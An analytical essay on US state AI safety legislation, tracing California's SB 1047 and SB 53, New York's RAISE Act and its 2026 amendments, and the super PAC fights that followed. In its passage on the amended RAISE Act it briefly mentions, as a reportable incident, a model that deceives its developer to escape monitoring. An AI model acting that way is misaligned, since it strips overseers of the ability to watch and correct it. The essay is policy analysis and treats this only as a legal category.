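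Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the main problem with SB 1047 was its technical mandates rather than liability. The company's own 2024 proposal included some liability for catastrophes, and when it explained in 2025 why it preferred SB 53, it criticised the earlier bill's technical mandates. SB 53 had dropped those too, along with the customer checks, the audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. So even if SB 53 succeeded because of its text, nobody can tell which deletion made the difference. Newsom's veto message doesn't settle the question, since it didn't mention liability.

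A strong rival explanation is that the governor saw the recommendations as his own. He had asked in 2024 for a framework based on evidence, his experts had supplied one in a report, and Wiener had built the bill around it. But Newsom did not follow their advice closely. They wanted outside verification, and the final bill had no audits. They also warned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, because small ones such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. The trade groups quoted this warning against SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Newsom had given a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, but he signed SB 53 anyway. The report seems to have mattered more as political cover than as policy guidance.

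Newsom's staff helped with the drafting, which may have mattered just as much. Wiener had complained that Newsom's objections to SB 1047 came too late for amendments. In 2025 the governor's office took part in the discussions before the final vote, and a governor has little reason to veto a text his staff helped negotiate. But the office may have taken part only because Wiener had already dropped liability.

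The quieter industry campaign raises the same difficulty. If companies fought less hard because they no longer faced liability, then dropping it helped the bill by reducing opposition. If they lacked public sympathy after the moratorium, or had decided to concentrate on Washington, Newsom would have faced less pressure in 2025 whatever the bill contained. An early September article in Transformer suggested that Ron Conway or other investors might still talk him into a second veto. There is no public account of whether they tried.

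The moratorium's defeat is only a limited explanation for SB 53's success, because there was no moratorium in 2024 either, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The defeat may still have changed the mood, and Wiener's July press release described SB 53 as building on the 99 to 1 vote. The federal administration had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom had pointed to the safety guidance that federal officials were developing under President Biden. By 2025 Biden's executive order on AI had been revoked, and Newsom could present SB 53 as California leading while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards".

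Wiener also mentioned that 2025 was the first year of his career in which the governor signed every bill he sent. None of these explanations neatly fits that fact. Perhaps Wiener had become more careful in general, or Newsom had become friendlier to him. Either change would have given SB 53 a better chance than SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to AI.

Dropping liability probably helped get SB 53 signed, but too much else changed after SB 1047 to isolate its effect. Newsom never received a bill that kept liability but had his experts' support and his staff's help, so we can't tell whether dropping it was necessary. We also can't tell whether dropping it would have been enough on its own in 2024, before he had a report to cite, because SB 1047 reached him with liability included.

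## What New York's RAISE Act shows about careful drafting

If poor drafting sank SB 1047, a better-drafted bill with the same purpose should have met less hostility. New York tried such a bill, the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, a Democratic assembly member from Manhattan, has a master's degree in computer science and spent nearly a decade in the technology industry. He wrote the first draft in August 2024, while Californians were still fighting over SB 1047. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the state Senate.

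Bores described his method in *The RAISE Act*, a May 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. He went through the public criticisms of the California bill and, by his own estimate, accepted about 95 percent of them. The RAISE Act's text supports a good deal of that claim. He also sent drafts to five or six major AI companies, asked them to mark anything they could not accept, and revised the text. Scott Wiener had also circulated his ideas early but heard almost nothing back. Bores got replies, probably because the California fight had taught companies to take such drafts seriously.

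### What Bores left out

Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* describes an early draft of the RAISE Act with no Board of Frontier Models, public computing cluster or shutdown requirement. Leaving out the shutdown requirement let Bores avoid the argument over the kill switch. "Parts of the criticism were in good faith," he said. He also left out customer checks, the provision that had reportedly worried Amazon.

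Bores's definitions were also narrower than SB 1047's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, left out SB 1047's catch-all clause and required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, which was twice California's damage figure. It kept SB 1047's categories for weapons of mass destruction and for models acting criminally with little human oversight, but dropped its separate cyberattack category. Bores told Labenz that companies would not have to plan for cyber risk in general, because "maybe that ship has sailed." The attorney general could seek fines and court orders, but not damages.

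Bores made the bill broader in one respect. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that was cheap to train, he added a clause on distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities). Under this clause, a distilled model could count as a frontier model even if it cost far less than $100 million to train. This partly answered Newsom's complaint about smaller models, though the clause still applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on training overall.

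All this was close to what Dean Ball had recommended after the veto. Bores had separate bills on deepfakes and data transparency, and in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* he compared a single comprehensive AI law to having "one economy bill". He worried that bundling everything would mean missing the chance to address many issues.

### The release ban

In the RAISE Act, Bores kept SB 1047's most demanding idea by prohibiting large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This made the act, like SB 1047, more than a transparency law.

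He presented the ban as modest because companies would design and run their own tests. Like California's working group, he cited the history of tobacco companies. If a company's own research found that a model could cause a catastrophe, the company would have to act on the finding.

Labenz asked how a developer could know that its testing had been good enough. Bores said courts would ask what a reasonable person would have done, which he called a "totally unsatisfying answer". About as many people had asked him for more specific rules as had asked for fewer instructions. He took this as a sign that he had struck the right balance, though it could equally mean that no wording would have satisfied both groups.

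The RAISE Act left out the kill switch, but this did not settle the dispute over open models. Labenz pointed out that a rule that treats open and closed models alike is harder for open developers such as Meta to meet. He imagined Meta finishing a powerful new model and being unable to show that it was safe to release. Bores replied that anyone who would keep bioweapon instructions secret already accepts some limit on openness, and that legislators could amend the law if it began to shut down open development. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but founders had worried that SB 1047 would end their free access to the best models, and that worry applied to his bill too.

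### How the audits disappeared

Labenz suggested a compromise: the law would require a safety plan but be less strict about what counts as an unreasonable risk. Bores replied that the bill was already a compromise. He also called third-party audits and whistleblower protections core parts of the bill. Within about a month, legislators had removed both but left the release ban in place.

The March text required an outside auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year. Open States, a legislative tracking site, lists revised versions of the bill on 3 and 9 June. The legislature passed the 9 June version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on 12 June. It has no audit requirement or whistleblower section.

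In MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, Bores's office explained the second cut by saying that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. In May, Bores had told Labenz that the section added one protection to existing law, for reporting a catastrophic risk that might not be illegal. By that account, the cut removed only that protection.

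There is no similar public explanation for dropping the audits. The most likely reason is industry pressure, because a coalition of trade groups and think tanks had attacked the audits in May, but the only evidence is the timing. Expert opinion was moving toward outside checks. California's working group recommended them on 17 June, five days after New York's legislature passed a bill without them.

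Legislators took out the audits and whistleblower protections six months before the governor proposed her changes, but some later accounts credit these cuts to her. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, lists both among the things that the 2026 amendments removed.

### The campaign against the bill

The coalition's May letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, repeated much of the case against SB 1047. The signatories said that the bill was premature and would hurt startups, and that legislators should regulate misuse of AI instead of the development of models. They compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident, a comparison John Bailey had made in California. NetChoice and the R Street Institute had also published letters against SB 1047.

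The June text dealt with several of the coalition's specific complaints. The signatories objected to the audits, and legislators removed them. They objected to tying fines to a company's computing costs and number of staff, and the final bill set fixed maximums. They said developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models. The June text held developers responsible only if their activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result, and better precautions could have prevented it. The signatories also complained that New York was trying to regulate the whole country. The March text had set no geographical limit, but the June text covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which still included nearly every leading model.

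Opponents kept campaigning after these changes. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), the Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The May letter, which the Chamber had signed, put the number of AI startups in the state at just over 2,000. Mowshowitz replied that none of these startups would have to do anything. He was right about the bill's direct duties, which applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before the vote and reportedly called legislators.

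In July, Gounardes and Bores (2025) accused large technology companies and venture capitalists of paying for a "disinformation campaign". By November, a super PAC was targeting Bores's campaign for Congress.

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* raised a better objection, that the bill gave the attorney general too much discretion over what counted as an unreasonable risk. A judge would have made the final decision, but the attorney general could have chosen which company to sue and asked the court to block a release. Ball had feared something similar from SB 1047.

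Despite this, the bill passed the Assembly 119 to 22 and the Senate 58 to 1, based on the party totals Mowshowitz gives. Bores's careful preparation may have contributed to these margins, but he told Labenz that most New York bills pass unanimously or nearly so. SB 1047 had also passed its first Senate vote almost unanimously, before most of the fight began.

### Hochul's rewrite

Unlike Newsom, New York Governor Kathy Hochul could sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) reported that Hochul did this with roughly one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors. Legislators are not legally required to pass the changes, but they always have.

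Bores had presented this to Labenz as an advantage, since the bill would not have to be "this or nothing". He gave a better definition of a frontier model as an example of a possible change. Mowshowitz relayed a forecast by OpenAI's o3-pro model that gave the bill a 65 percent chance of becoming law unchanged and a 15 percent chance of becoming law with amendments. At that point SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, so Hochul had no finished law to copy.

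The RAISE Act formally reached Governor Kathy Hochul on 9 December, and she sent it back with the whole text crossed out. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that her replacement was almost word for word SB 53, which AI companies and startups had been urging New York to match. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor treated this as her best offer and legislators would not accept it. The two sides then negotiated some stricter terms, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, the same month as a federal executive order aimed at state AI laws.

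Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature passed the agreed changes early in 2026, and she signed them on 27 March. They repeal the June text and replace it with a new one, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

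| Term | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
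| Theft of a model's weights | The developer reports it if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The developer reports it only if it leads to death or injury | The developer reports it only if it leads to death or injury |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
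| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules; the attorney general enforces the law | No comparable power to make rules |
| Special whistleblower protection | None | None | Yes |

The sponsors' best-known gain was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Companies also have to report once they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. But the final law covers far fewer incidents than the June text. Under the June text, a stolen model or a serious failure of safety controls could count before anybody was hurt, if it showed that critical harm had become more likely. Under the final law, most incidents count only after death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New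 York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but about roughly the same small set of events.

The new office may be the more important gain. It can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so it might recover some of the lost information without another vote in the legislature. It probably can't restore the release ban, because its role is to carry out the law, which no longer contains one. The amended law also omits the June text's provision letting the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation.

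### Going beyond California or matching it

The sponsors treated the deal as a victory. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The New York law is arguably stronger than SB 53 on deadlines, fines for repeat violations and rulemaking, but it lacks SB 53's special protection for some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

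AI companies that wanted the two laws to match could quote Bores himself. He had once copied a California rule on employees' inventions word for word, and the technology industry supported it because it created no extra work. He told Labenz that one standard was "way better" than several and that he was happy to copy other states. Conflicting rules weren't a major concern in May 2025, he said, because no state had yet passed a frontier AI law, but California passed one that September.

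The remaining differences are fairly small. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some of the New York provisions a "marked departure" from California's, but Cooley thought companies could run one compliance programme for both states if they allowed for the differences. A company that can report within 72 hours in New York can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. The critics have a stronger case against the new office because its future rules could widen the differences between the two states' requirements, though the sponsors see that possibility as one of the attractions.

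### How much the wording mattered

The RAISE Act lacked most of the features that critics blamed for SB 1047's trouble, yet many of the same organisations attacked it with the same arguments. This is fairly good evidence that drafting faults were not the main cause of the hostility to SB 1047, but it is weaker evidence about how drafting affected people who were open to persuasion. Trade groups that object to any regulation of AI models would have opposed both bills regardless of wording. But Bores told Tech Brew that some venture capital firms and New York startups supported the RAISE Act, and its less alarming text may have helped to win them over.

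Hochul's changes also suggest that substance mattered more than wording. She removed the release ban and cut the fines by 90 percent, but she accepted a new regulator, which Bores had originally left out after the criticism of SB 1047. Drafting may still have mattered, since she complained about specificity and "unreasonable risk" is a vague phrase, but she could have asked for a clearer definition. The text she chose is more specific about what companies must publish and lets them decide how much risk is too much.

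Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would replace its text, so her signature doesn't prove that careful drafting works. Governor Newsom could only accept or reject SB 1047. Under New York's procedure, he might have turned it into a disclosure law in 2024, so his veto and her signature may partly reflect the two states' different rules for signing bills.

SB 53 both helped the New York bill and limited it. On the day Newsom signed it, Gounardes and Bores said California had shown that safeguards were possible, and called on New York to help create a "de facto national standard". Hochul could adopt a text that another Democratic governor had signed, which made a veto harder to justify. But any provision stricter than SB 53 now needed its own defence. The sponsors won faster reporting, more detailed plans and a regulator with some power of its own, but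 did not restore any duty to keep a dangerous model off the market.

The bill's supporters may have lost that duty because of timing. New York's legislature passed the bill three months before California's passed SB 53, but Hochul did not act until December. If she had decided in the summer, she would probably still have wanted changes, and she might have vetoed the bill. But the companies lobbying her would have had to write and defend their own alternative.

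## What the conflict with the technology industry cost

A year after helping to defeat SB 1047, some investors set up a political fund of about $100 million and spent part of it opposing the author of the RAISE Act. According to one account, SB 1047 contributed to this by frightening investors and developers who might have been open to persuasion and turning them into organised opponents. According to another, they would have fought any binding rule, and an open fight at least showed voters and politicians where each side stood.

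If SB 1047 created the opposition, the people who led it should have been neutral or friendly towards AI rules before Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and should have relaxed when later bills asked for less. Hostility that began before the bill and continued against milder ones would suggest that they objected to binding rules as such. What they said and did before 2024 is more useful evidence than their reaction to the milder bills, because an industry that has already hired lobbyists and raised money may keep fighting for that reason alone.

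### What investors thought before the bill

Andreessen Horowitz ran the most prominent investor campaign against SB 1047, but its founders had formed their views earlier. Marc Andreessen called the AI risk movement a cult in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. That October, he argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. In December 2023 his partner Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would support candidates who favoured new technology and oppose those who wanted to hold it back, whatever their other views. Wiener had published his outline by then, but hardly anyone had reacted to it.

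Andreessen Horowitz was hostile to the case for AI safety, and had decided to spend money on elections, before SB 1047 existed. A milder bill might have drawn a less aggressive campaign from the firm, but it is hard to believe the firm would have supported it.

Opponents of the bill often called its supporters "doomers", a word that covers people who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone and people who merely want companies to write safety plans. This let opponents attack the bill by attacking a belief its text did not depend on. The tactic probably worked best on startup founders, many of whom had sincere worries about open models and little time to read amendments. They are the people the fight most likely turned against safety advocates, but founders of small companies did not fund what came next.

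OpenAI fits the first account better, because it appears to have turned from an ally into an opponent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Fifteen months later the company opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, became one of the biggest donors to the industry's election fund. But Altman's testimony is poor evidence that OpenAI would have accepted a different state bill. Many companies favor regulation in general more than they favor specific rules, and licensing was a distant prospect when Altman recommended it, whereas SB 1047 was close to becoming law when OpenAI objected.

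### Leading the Future

The fund, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million, according to federal filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network spends through two committees, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

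Its timing makes SB 1047 a less likely trigger than the Senate's vote on the federal moratorium. The industry had won the SB 1047 fight eleven months earlier, when Newsom vetoed the bill, but had lost the moratorium fight only the month before.

The investors also had a recent success to copy. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the new committees as modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, punishing candidates who wanted stricter rules and rewarding allies in both parties. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its main donors. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year. After seeing that, investors would have been tempted to try the same with AI even if Wiener had never written a bill.

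Leading the Future probably had less to spend than its announcements suggested. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* put its fundraising at more than $125 million by February 2026. But AI super PACs on both sides spent a combined total of only $79 million on congressional races, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Donors may not have paid everything they pledged, which would explain some of the gap. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

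### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. At that price, $100 million would pay for about twelve such campaigns, far too few to defeat every legislator who might write an AI bill, so the strategy depended on making the others afraid of being next.

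An early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A later $1 million advertisement attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and called him a hypocrite for now wanting limits on AI. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had given money to Leading the Future. Bores said he had left Palantir over its work for the immigration authorities. The later advertisement suggests that the group's strategists doubted that opposing AI rules would win votes in Manhattan, since it attacked Bores as too close to the technology industry.

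Safety advocates had their own money by then. Public First, a network that favours stronger rules, began a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Sataua puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, while Sledge counts $21.3 million spent by the two networks together, for and against him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports $19.26 million spent for him and $8.15 million against, probably because it includes other groups on his side. On any of these figures, the safety side outspent the industry by between 1.6 and 2.4 to one.

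Bores lost on 23 June 2026, with 35 percent of the vote to 39.1 percent for Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies associated with the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

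Nobody can say whether the attacks decided the race, which had a four-point margin. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on it, at least $12 million of which came from people outside the AI fight, and Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he once worked for. The attacks also made Bores much better known than most state legislators. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that his defeat was neither a simple victory for AI money nor a sign that later candidates would avoid talking about safety.

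The race gives some support to the idea that an open fight is useful. Axios noted that industry groups' spending made AI a more visible issue, and voters could see who was paying to defeat the author of a safety law. But he still lost, and he might have been more useful in Congress than as a well-known former candidate.

### OpenAI's subpoena to Nathan Calvin

OpenAI had also used the courts. In August 2025, while legislators were weakening SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from the company to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode. Calvin wrote on X in October, after Newsom had signed the bill, that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

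The subpoena was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the brief raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. Calvin said Musk was not funding it and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

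Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money better than it accounts for the request for messages to legislators about a state bill. Even if a subpoena produces nothing, a small group has to spend time and legal fees on it, and its contacts may become more careful about what they write. But OpenAI's immediate dispute with Encode was over the restructuring, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a different SB 1047 would have avoided conflict with the industry.

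It also embarrassed OpenAI in front of its own staff. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company's conduct did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

### Public First and Scott Wiener's election

Public First is safety advocates' closest counterpart to Leading the Future. It too has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions more to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections.

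Anthropic is less separate from election spending than that condition suggests. If a group needs $10 million for public education and $5 million for elections, a $10 million gift for education frees other donors' money for elections. Anthropic can truthfully say that its own money did not buy campaign advertisements, but its gift made it easier for Public First to buy them.

Wiener was the other 2026 congressional candidate who had written a state safety law. He ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. In mid-October, Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reported that Public First Action had put another $3 million into supporting him. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) later reported that his campaign had received more than $3 million from the group.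 Federal law does not let anyone give a candidate that much directly, so this must have been independent spending on his behalf.

Wiener won a tight race in November. His opponents had criticised Public First's link to Anthropic, and he replied that the group had chosen him for his record as the first American legislator to propose AI rules and get them passed. He had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost ten years and would have been a strong candidate without the group's support, so his victory doesn't show that safety money won him the seat. It does show that writing SB 1047 did not end his career.

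The fight doesn't seem to have made Wiener more cautious either. He now supports a powerful federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch requirement, all of which go further than SB 53. He may not be able to get any of these enacted, because he will be a first-term member of a large House majority. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, thought it unclear how much influence he would have.

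### Investors, companies and their employees

By late 2026 the investors had achieved less with their money than they had hoped. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its Republican committee and a group that campaigns for data centres together spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

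White explains that super PACs can still report impressive records by giving small sums to many candidates who are almost certain to win, which also rewards friends. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same caution should apply to groups that safety advocates like. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports AI and data centre rules, won all six of its races, but that record means little unless some of them were close.

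Candidates who took AI money may have lost for other reasons. Democrats won almost everywhere, and most Republicans with support from either AI network lost. Defending Our Values spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, a Florida Republican, who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". That resentment hurt the industry more than anything safety advocates had done in Sacramento.

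Technology companies divided more than they united in the years after SB 1047. Anthropic funded one side of the election fight, while OpenAI's president and investors funded the other. OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law in 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects companies to keep softening their opposition because they don't want to antagonise a Democratic Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2028. If that is right, companies respond to who holds power at least as much as to how a bill treats them, and any resentment left over from 2024 has only a limited effect on their positions.

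Employees often disagreed with their employers. More than a hundred current and former staff of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. By Curi's account, an internal revolt at OpenAI in 2026 was part of the reason Brockman withdrew his second donation. Safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, spent $48 million on the elections. Guardrails Alliance, a group supported by technology workers, raised $11.7 million. These people could join a campaign about whether their own employers were being careful enough, but they would have been hard to recruit for one against the technology industry as a whole.

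The industry's aggression also created opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving money because of Leading the Future. Eliosoff, who gave to both parties, had seen crypto donors shape candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want politicians to keep quiet about AI for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity".

The investors' early hostility and the industry's continued resistance to milder bills both fit the second account well. The first account may be right about founders and some company staff, but there is little sign that they became organised opponents. SB 1047 gave the industry a cause to rally around and probably made some later conversations harder, but the money and the will to spend it came mostly from elsewhere.

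### Keeping AI safety from becoming partisan

SB 1047 did not divide people neatly by party, but by October 2026 the parties had moved apart. Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Scherer, who traced the change to Trump's second inauguration, where technology billionaires sat behind the president. Trump's hostility to AI regulation then reinforced the change. SB 1047, a vetoed state bill, can't have contributed much to it.

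Some advocates want to use the change. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders disagreed with most Americans about AI and that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly". Her group also opposes some sitting Democrats, and other Democrats have warned that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so relying on one party is unlikely to work. Leading the Future made this point when it called on anyone serious about safety to build a broad coalition. The argument was convenient for a group trying to slow regulation down, but it is correct. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 seats. They would then need four Republican votes, as well as the president's signature. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, those four votes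 will be harder to get.

Richard Ngo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, had warned in 2024 that safety advocates were bad at seeing how they looked to other people. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he argued that attempts to control others tend to backfire, and that failure makes advocates more worried, so they seek more control and provoke more resistance. He advised them to do work that would help if the rest of the world chose to cooperate, and predicted that more people would join them as AI became more capable.

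Ngo later argued that the field had entered a third stage. After working out its ideas and then recruiting people to act on them, it was now influencing events on a scale where bad judgement could do serious harm. He cited environmentalism as a well-meaning movement that had gone wrong, and wanted advocates to think much more about politics and society. Some readers objected that his examples leaned to the libertarian right. Ngo, who had planned to offer prizes for research on these questions, conceded that his list might be too skewed.

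Ngo's prediction about allies has held up well, and the spiral he described fits the super PACs better than it fits SB 1047. Leading the Future's spending alarmed safety donors, whose own spending gave the other side a new target. Curi reports that Trump's allies have opened a campaign against Anthropic and the safety advocates connected with effective altruism. But Ngo's advice is hard to apply to legislation, because every safety law is an attempt to control somebody. Investors mostly did not answer Wiener's early invitations. Advocates can explain themselves better and choose less alarming demands, but they eventually have to ask for a rule that a company would prefer not to follow.

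Leicht worries more about how advocates spend their money. He argues that spending too narrowly and too visibly galvanises opponents and raises suspicion. Heavy spending by the technology industry had already led some candidates to stop talking about AI, and he fears that safety money could have the same effect. He wants that money to reach candidates across the political spectrum, and complains that a handful of groups with similar tactics dominate safety work in Washington.

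Public First's record is a partial answer to his point, since the group backed Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, as well as Bores and Wiener. But it spent $274,485 on Ricketts's race and about $15 million on Bores's, more than fifty times as much. Voters who noticed its spending would mostly have seen an Anthropic-backed group trying to elect a Democrat in Manhattan.

### The charge of serving one company

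Once Anthropic began paying for pro-regulation campaigns, critics could easily argue that it was serving its own interests. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour a company over its competitors. A rich developer can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new one can, so even a sensible safety rule may help Anthropic commercially.

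SB 53 and the RAISE Act give this charge limited support, because their heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and spare the small companies that a would-be monopolist would most want to burden. The safety side's funders are also more varied than the charge implies, and include a cryptocurrency investor and employees of Anthropic's main rival.

A more troubling possibility is that advocates will avoid demands Anthropic dislikes. The company wanted a weaker SB 1047 and got much of what it asked for, before it was paying anyone to campaign. Groups that now depend on its money, or hope for some, have a reason to be more accommodating next time, even if nobody tells them to be. Ngo, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as richard_ngo, wrote that Anthropic is implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. Curi notes that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety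 groups, also has close ties to many of the company's executives.

Advocates already disagree, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to make sure that the most responsible ones stay in the lead. Anthropic's business depends on the second approach. An advocate may favor it for good reasons, but it is harder to defend in public if Anthropic is paying for the campaign.

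The charge hurt Bores in Manhattan. Lasher could promise voters independence from both AI companies, even though one side wanted stricter rules and the other wanted looser ones. Bores had written a law that binds Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but the $15 million spent to help him made it easier to present him as one company's candidate.

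## Passing state laws before Congress acts

SB 1047's sponsors pursued the bill in California because they expected little from Congress. On 15 August 2024, eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, urged Newsom to veto it if it reached him. Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this an "admittedly unusual move".

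The passages quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) mostly concern immature science and the bill's neglect of present harms such as deepfakes. Four days later, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren and Eshoo told the Assembly's speaker that states should sometimes defer to Congress, including on SB 1047's subject. OpenAI wrote much the same to Wiener on 21 August and cited the delegation's opposition.

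### The case for leaving it to Washington

OpenAI (2024) based its case for federal rather than state regulation mainly on national security. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes knowledge that defence, intelligence and standards agencies have and a state attorney general mostly lacks. People with that knowledge are scarce, and the company warned that states competing for them would dilute the federal government's expertise. It was willing to let states regulate bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centres.

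Lofgren and Eshoo added that an open model kept out of California could still be published in another state and downloaded in California. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and pointed out that only the federal government could negotiate international rules. They had defended California's privacy laws and clean-air exemptions against preemption, so they didn't oppose state laws in general.

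The argument about expertise is good, because SB 1047 would have required courts to judge precautions against weapons that few state officials understand. The argument about downloads is weaker. SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so it would have missed only developers willing to give up the state's market. A federal law would have a similar gap for models published in China.

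Another risk was that companies would withhold products from a state with its own rules. In an earlier letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren noted that Meta had just kept advanced models out of Europe because of its rules. Wiener replied that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and been wrong.

### The case for going first

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that Congress had passed no major technology law except the TikTok ban since "computers used floppy disks to share data". California had written its own rules on privacy and net neutrality because Congress had not. Those state rules also undercut OpenAI's claim that AI should be regulated federally, as the internet is.

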